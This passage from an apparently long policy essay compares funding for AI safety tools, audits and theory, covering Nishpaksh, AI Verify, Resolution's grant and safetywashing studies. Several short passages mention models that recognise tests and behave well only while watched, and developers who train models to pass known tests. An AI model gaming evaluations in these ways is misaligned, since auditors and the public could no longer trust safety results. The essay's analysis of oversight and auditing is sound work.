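$M_{ij}$ is the result of measure $j$ for the model under test, $M'_j$ is the result for a baseline model treated as fair, and $n$ is the number of measures. The Fairness Score is 1 minus a combination of the indexes for attributes such as race and sex, so a model that matches the baseline exactly scores 1.

Prakash and colleagues tried the tool on COMPAS, a well-known set of American defendants' records, with models that predict who will reoffend within two years. They trained the baseline model to treat groups equally and two other models without that constraint. On the fairness measure, zero means equal treatment.

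| Measure | "Fair" baseline | Model with race bias | Model with gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Ratio of favourable decisions, minus 1 | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalised odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |

In Prakash and colleagues' figures, the model with race bias is closer to zero, and so to equal treatment, than the baseline on every measure, yet they conclude that the baseline comes closest. They may have swapped two labels, or the columns may compare different groups. Either way, the mistake matters because the Bias Index measures distance from the baseline. On these figures, the model with race bias has an index of about 0.20 entirely because it is nearer to equality than the supposedly fair baseline.

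The last row also doesn't match the paper's formula, which defines equalised odds as the sum of two gaps. That would make it 0.352 for the baseline, twice the printed value. The software may still calculate everything correctly. But a company could lose a contract because of a bad fairness score, so India should pay an outside team to reproduce this example before anyone relies on the certificates.

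Nishpaksh can assess a model that scores loan applications from a table of data, but not a chatbot. Its developers plan to add support for images and text.

### What the download count shows

As of 17 November 2026, Nishpaksh had 1,100 views and four downloads on the government's portal, AIKosh. It accounted for almost half of all views of the portal's 12 tools but only 3% of downloads. Another fairness tool there had 17 downloads from 125 views.

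The portal's download count misses some kinds of use. IIIT Delhi also links to the code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. And one copy can serve many audits. If the telecom centre installed Nishpaksh once and certified 50 models with it, the portal would show one download. But the developers may have made some of the four downloads themselves to check that the link worked.

The telecom centre is the best place to look for evidence of real use, because it wrote the standard and helped build the tool. The number of fairness certificates it has issued using Nishpaksh reports would be a better measure of use than any download count. IIIT Delhi's page about the tool doesn't name an organisation that has used it. Companies have little reason to fill in a long questionnaire about bias if no customer or regulator asks them for the certificate.

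CivicDataLab's *ParakhAI* describes a way for citizens to help design and check systems that affect benefits, punishments or opportunities, and to report unfair treatment. Its makers want to adapt it to people's languages, regions and digital skills. The portal's list didn't include ParakhAI, although CivicDataLab links to a platform of its own. A better measure of its use than downloads would be how many people's complaints led an agency to correct a decision.

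The government planned to put four tools on AIKosh between September and December 2025, Elets eGov reported. Of the 12 tools there in November 2026, only Nishpaksh clearly came from the first call's eight projects. IndiaAI's head said the aim was to let anyone building an AI application test it themselves, according to Outlook Business' *Govt, academia developing AI tools for bias detection, privacy and auditing*. Careless developers won't download the tools, so this approach is useful only to careful ones.

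| Project | Who paid | Known outside users | Stage of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | AISI | Apollo, METR and other governments' teams | Routine use |
| NDIF | NSF | No figures found | Unclear |
| METR's assessments | Mostly donors | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI take part | Routine use, by the companies' consent |
| Nishpaksh | IndiaAI | None named | Public code |
| ParakhAI | IndiaAI | None named | Platform online, use unknown |

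The projects with clear users had them from the beginning. AISI's staff needed Inspect for their next test, and METR's researchers run the tests they design. India's calls brought in one likely user, the telecom centre, but nobody has shown that it needs Nishpaksh for its daily work. The Indian projects are younger than Inspect, so some of them may still gain users.

### Where existing tools fall short

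Free software for measuring bias was already easy to find. Prakash and colleagues compared Nishpaksh with several other toolkits, including Microsoft's Fairlearn, Google's What-If Tool and IBM's AI Fairness 360, which has over 70 measures of bias and nine methods of reducing it. They found that the other toolkits didn't follow any national standard for certification, mostly assessed the finished model and gave little help in choosing a limit for a particular use. The other toolkits also didn't produce a report ready for a certifier.

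Prakash and colleagues are right that one more measure of bias would add little. A hospital and a recruitment agency may both get a difference of 0.15 from the same software, and neither can tell from that number whether to stop using the model. But Prakash and colleagues had their own tool to promote, and they gave a lot of weight to an Indian standard that IBM had no reason to follow.

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 and made it open source in 2023. It combines software tests for fairness, robustness and explainability with a checklist of a company's procedures. The company runs it on its own model and can show customers the report. AI Verify doesn't set a pass mark, and customers have to trust that the company tested the same model it sells.

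In January 2026 the British government contracted the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax over four years from April 2026. The Centre is meant to speed up the creation of new tests, research good ways to evaluate highly capable systems and help companies check their auditing products (DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026)). It could also give buyers a way to judge tools from the government's procurement competition on agent security.

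DSIT gave the laboratory the contract without a competition, saying that no other supplier could reasonably do the work. That is plausible for a national measurement body. The performance targets are less convincing. They require at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint projects or industry events in total, and the Centre could meet both without any auditor using one of its tests. DSIT could add a target for the number of outside auditors who have used the Centre's methods on a real product.

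### Will audit laws create customers?

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI developers from 2028, which would give auditors steady income and a reason to buy or build good software. California's approach includes a registry of auditors, which could help developers find an auditor and help the public see who is doing the work. Legal requirements did more than grants to get watermarks into ChatGPT's text, and the same may be true for audits.

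There may be too few auditors. If ten developers each need six auditors for three months, which is a guess, the work will take 15 people a full year. METR, one of the most experienced groups, lists 25 technical staff, and they have other work to do. Large accounting and consulting firms will probably fill the gap, and Anthropic is already working with Accenture as an evaluator. These firms can hire quickly, but they may have few people who can tell when a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test.

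Auditors also have a conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them. Suppose one firm finds serious problems in a fifth of the models it examines and another finds them in a twentieth. A developer that only wants to satisfy the law will hire the more lenient firm, and the stricter one will lose business. A registry that merely lists names wouldn't prevent this. The state could assign auditors, or have a second team repeat a few audits each year and publish any large differences.

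Philanthropies could pay for those repeat audits, which no developer has a reason to buy. They could also pay for tests that developers haven't seen, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Both would be more useful before the first audits in 2028, because auditors will tend to keep the methods they start with.

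## Should funders aim at deployable tools at all?

Many of the publicly funded tools built so far have no known regular users, so a funder might reasonably ask whether to support basic research instead. The main argument for tools is that AI is already harming people. A police laboratory that gets a good voice detector can use it on fraud cases this year, while a theorem about how neural networks learn may not help anyone for a decade.

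Tools also produce feedback, such as Apollo's requests for new features in Inspect, AISI's testing software. Even a failure can be useful, as when tests showed that supposedly unlearned knowledge comes back. Nobody can run such tests on a theory about systems that don't exist yet.

### Won't companies build them anyway?

One argument against funding deployable tools is that a grant mostly saves a company money if the company would have built the tool anyway. Google paid for SynthID, for example, and several AI companies were filtering their training data before AISI helped publish a test of the method. On this view, public money should go to work that companies neglect and outsiders can do well.

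OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The company says AI labs are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and it wants independent researchers to explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas".

Coefficient Giving has put far more money behind this view than anyone else. In 2026 it awarded up to $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional and $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing power the group needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used in February, the total is about £119 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's budget.

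Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants good reasons to expect that it will be safe. One approach is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who is right. Resolution hopes to prove that, under certain assumptions, training a system this way for long enough and on enough data makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare. It also plans experiments and wants AI to do much of the work. Resolution says that all its approaches could fail.

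The announced conditions for the $52 million concern Resolution's growth, not its discoveries. Better conditions would be hard to set because a theory project has no obvious equivalent of a trial in a police laboratory.

The Alignment Project has no official preference for theory, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), but it funds a good deal of theoretical work. In one project, economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules, incentives and control over what an AI system remembers could shape its behaviour. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, according to the AI Security Institute. If the method works, developers could better predict what kind of model training will produce.

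The choice between tools and theory depends on how likely each grant is to succeed, how much harm it would prevent, and whether someone else would do the work anyway. In an invented example, a £1 million grant for a tool has a 40% chance of preventing £10 million of harm, so it prevents £4 million on average. If there is a 75% chance that a company would have built the same tool, that falls to £1 million. A theory grant of the same size with a one in 500 chance of preventing £1 billion of harm prevents £2 million on average, which is less than the first figure but more than the second. If its chance is one in 5,000, it prevents only £200,000, and nobody knows how to tell a one in 500 chance from a one in 5,000 chance. By Resolution's own account, no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how the most advanced models work.

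The objection holds for image watermarks and probably for filtering. But it doesn't hold for tools that no company wants to exist, such as one that finds pirated books in a developer's training data, or for tools that serve people who can't pay, such as victims of fake sexual images. Funders can address this by choosing tools more carefully, for example by asking, as UK AISI has, for research that wouldn't happen without the grant.

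Theory is also much less neglected than it was. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Resolution grant alone is 13 times that amount, though it will cover several years.

Private money for theory may have displaced some public money. Resolution's founders include members of the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project, and their departure may be one reason AISI thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers.

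### Will today's tools work on tomorrow's systems?

UK AISI justifies the Alignment Project by saying that today's methods of training and controlling AI are "likely insufficient" for future systems. If most of the danger comes from those systems, tools that work only on current ones are a poor investment. But some tools depend on the weaknesses of today's models much more than others.

| Tool | What it relies on | What changes as AI improves |
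|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detectors | Mistakes and traces left by the generator | Generators make fewer mistakes, and new ones leave different traces |
| Watermarks | A mark the developer adds | The mark still works, but better rewriting software can remove it more cleanly |
| Provenance metadata | A secret key | Very little, unless someone steals the key |
| Search of training text | Open data and matching words | Models may reword more of what they have learned |
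| Unlearning after training | Knowledge staying hidden | Models may be better at reconstructing it from what remains |
| Filtering before training | Knowledge the model never had | Models may be better at working it out or looking it up |
| Tests of behaviour | The model behaving as it would in normal use | Models may recognise the test |
| Logs and access for auditors | The company's cooperation | Very little, if the model can't alter the logs |

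Detectors that look for mistakes depend most directly on the model being weak. Tests of behaviour also depend on this, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Watermarks and signed records don't depend on the model being weak. Inspect is in between, because AISI will have to replace individual tests, but the software that runs and logs them should still be useful.

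A tool can also be worth buying even if it won't last. A £2 million detector that prevented £500,000 of fraud a month would pay for itself in four months, so it wouldn't matter much if it were useless after two years.

Funders who choose theory over a detector that may stop working in two years risk getting theorems that never apply to a system anyone builds. Resolution, for example, isn't trying to prove guarantees for neural networks, the technology behind today's leading models. Its proofs will rest on assumptions about training that may not hold exactly, and its researchers will try to make real training match those assumptions as closely as they can. Resolution also points out that debate is useless if a safe outcome exists in theory but practical training never reaches it.

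### Does some safety research just make models more capable?

Another worry is that money for safety may pay for ordinary progress in AI. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used that word for presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. They combined 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score for each of a few dozen language models. Then they ranked the models by that score and by their results on various safety tests, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed:

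$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. The formula assumes no ties. The result is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What it measures | Agreement with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
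| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, reports that about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, do no safety work, and advertise a better score on TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting a version of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's makers had included that version only for comparison. That version's scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

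This is a problem for theory as well as for tools. Scalable oversight, one of Resolution's main subjects, is the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Research on it uses QuALITY and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and both mostly measure capability. But the criticism doesn't apply to the whole field, because oversight experiments test whether a weaker judge can get the right answer with help from a stronger model, and the stronger model's own score doesn't show this.

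The study is now more than two years old, and its models included Llama-3 and others of that generation. It includes a warning that the correlations could change as models improved. Later work supports the general worry but gives reason to distrust any single figure. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four safety tests for AI agents, run on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. On one test, the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless correlated at 0.85 with general knowledge among the first nine models, but at only 0.16 among 20.

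The tests also ranked the models' safety differently. Of the 18 models run on all three main tests, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, and the worst at recognising harmless records. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a weak model may look safe because it can't do the task. On the test of judging records, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the official measure.

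*Safetywashing* also compared different models, which can't show whether a particular technique makes one of them safer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability substantially more than general progress would predict. A funder can check this for its own projects by requiring the team to test the same model's safety and general ability before and after applying the technique.

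A model with a better safety score isn't necessarily less dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is better than GPT-2 at almost everything but may be more dangerous because it could help design a weapon.

The objection applies only weakly to the four kinds of tool. A watermark doesn't make a model more capable, and unlearning is supposed to make it less capable in one subject. On the dangerous-knowledge questions used to test unlearning, more capable models had worse safety scores, so by Ren and colleagues' standard unlearning is a good problem to work on. But they also say that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a test is good, and many of this test's biology answers can be guessed without knowing any biology.

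Companies can still use these tools as cover. A developer can advertise a text watermark while letting hardly anyone use the detector.

### Does company money bend a public fund?

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's budget and pays for about 12 grants of average size. The fear is that a company contributing to a public fund will steer the fund towards research the company wants or away from research that could embarrass it.

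OpenAI says it had no influence on the selection and that its money allowed more of the already vetted projects to go ahead. The dates support this. Applications closed in September 2025, and OpenAI did not appear among the backers until February 2026. Anthropic's influence is harder to rule out, because it was a partner from the start and provided computing resources.

Backers could have influence under the rules, because they can apply their own scoring criteria and limits on publication can depend on who is paying. AISI told applicants it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but its published guidance doesn't define a conflict or specify who would have to step aside.

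Two members of the project's advisory board also have ties to AI companies. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted, but the UK government listed him only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. It is normal for company experts to sit on advisory boards, and nothing suggests that either of them favoured their company. The government should still have mentioned Kolter's OpenAI role when it announced the company's donation.

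There seems to be no public case of a company blocking or rescuing a particular piece of research, but influence on the choice of topic would be harder to see. The project funds research on making AI systems behave well, which companies like, and little research on checking what companies say about their systems. OpenAI's description of what outsiders should do has the same gap. However, a simpler explanation for the project's interest in theory is that Irving's team ran it, and the team's members have since helped found an organisation devoted to similar questions.

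AISI could settle much of this by publishing each backer's scores and saying which projects would have lost without a company's support. It could also accept company money only after the ranking is final, as OpenAI says happened in its case. But if AISI had refused the money altogether, about 12 projects might have gone unfunded.

The case for refusing industry money is stronger when the research is meant to monitor the companies. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) studied how outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control, and concluded that sustained funding from outside the industry would help more than any other structural change. Its evidence includes 14 expert interviews, but people who want to build a monitoring system can be expected to say that it needs funding.

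### One donor behind many projects

Philanthropy can replace company money, but most of it comes from very few people. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* calls Coefficient Giving the biggest funder in the field by far and says most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

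Some apparently separate organisations depend on the same funder, Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. The research group FAR.AI runs its own grant programme, but its *Grantmaking* page says the money comes from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant. Transformer, which reports on AI funding, discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder. Coefficient Giving is also Resolution's only funder for now.

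Few people decide which projects get funded. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The Resolution grant took six weeks from the first conversation, compared with IndiaAI's ten months. This speed is an advantage, but an unusual idea that those few people dislike may find no other funder. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance, but most of that money depends on a tiny number of advisers.

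A donor that can start funding quickly can also stop quickly when a grant ends. Coefficient Giving staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. If Coefficient Giving later changed its priorities, Redwood would need to find about $35 million a year elsewhere. The $5 million that the AI Safety Fund gave its 11 recipients would cover about seven weeks of that. Tools are especially vulnerable to a loss of funding because their users need continuous updates. A public funder could keep a small reserve to maintain useful tools for six months while their makers look for new money.

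More donors are probably coming, but they may not be independent of the AI industry. Resolution expects large sums from the OpenAI Foundation, and more after Anthropic sells shares to the public. Donors whose wealth comes from an AI company may hesitate to pay for an audit that could lower the company's value.

### How to divide £10 million

How a funder splits its budget should depend on what it thinks of these objections. The table gives one reasonable split for each view, but the exact amounts are a matter of judgement.

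| If the funder mainly believes that | Trials and upkeep of tools | Independent tests and audits | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| People need protection from today's AI | £6m | £3m | £1m |
| Companies will build the tools they want | £3m, for users who can't pay | £3m | £4m |
| Today's tools will soon stop working | £1m | £4m | £5m |
| Many safety scores are misleading | £2m | £6m | £2m |
| Company money distorts research | £3m | £6m | £1m |

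Independent testing gets at least £3 million in every row. Companies have little reason to pay for tests they don't control, and an outsider must eventually check whether a watermark or a new theory of training works.

Even a funder that expects today's tools to fail should hesitate to give £5 million to a large theory group like Resolution, since that would add only about 4% to Resolution's grant. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and worries that this may reduce those researchers' opportunities. If a junior position costs £125,000 a year, £5 million could instead pay for 20 of them for two years.
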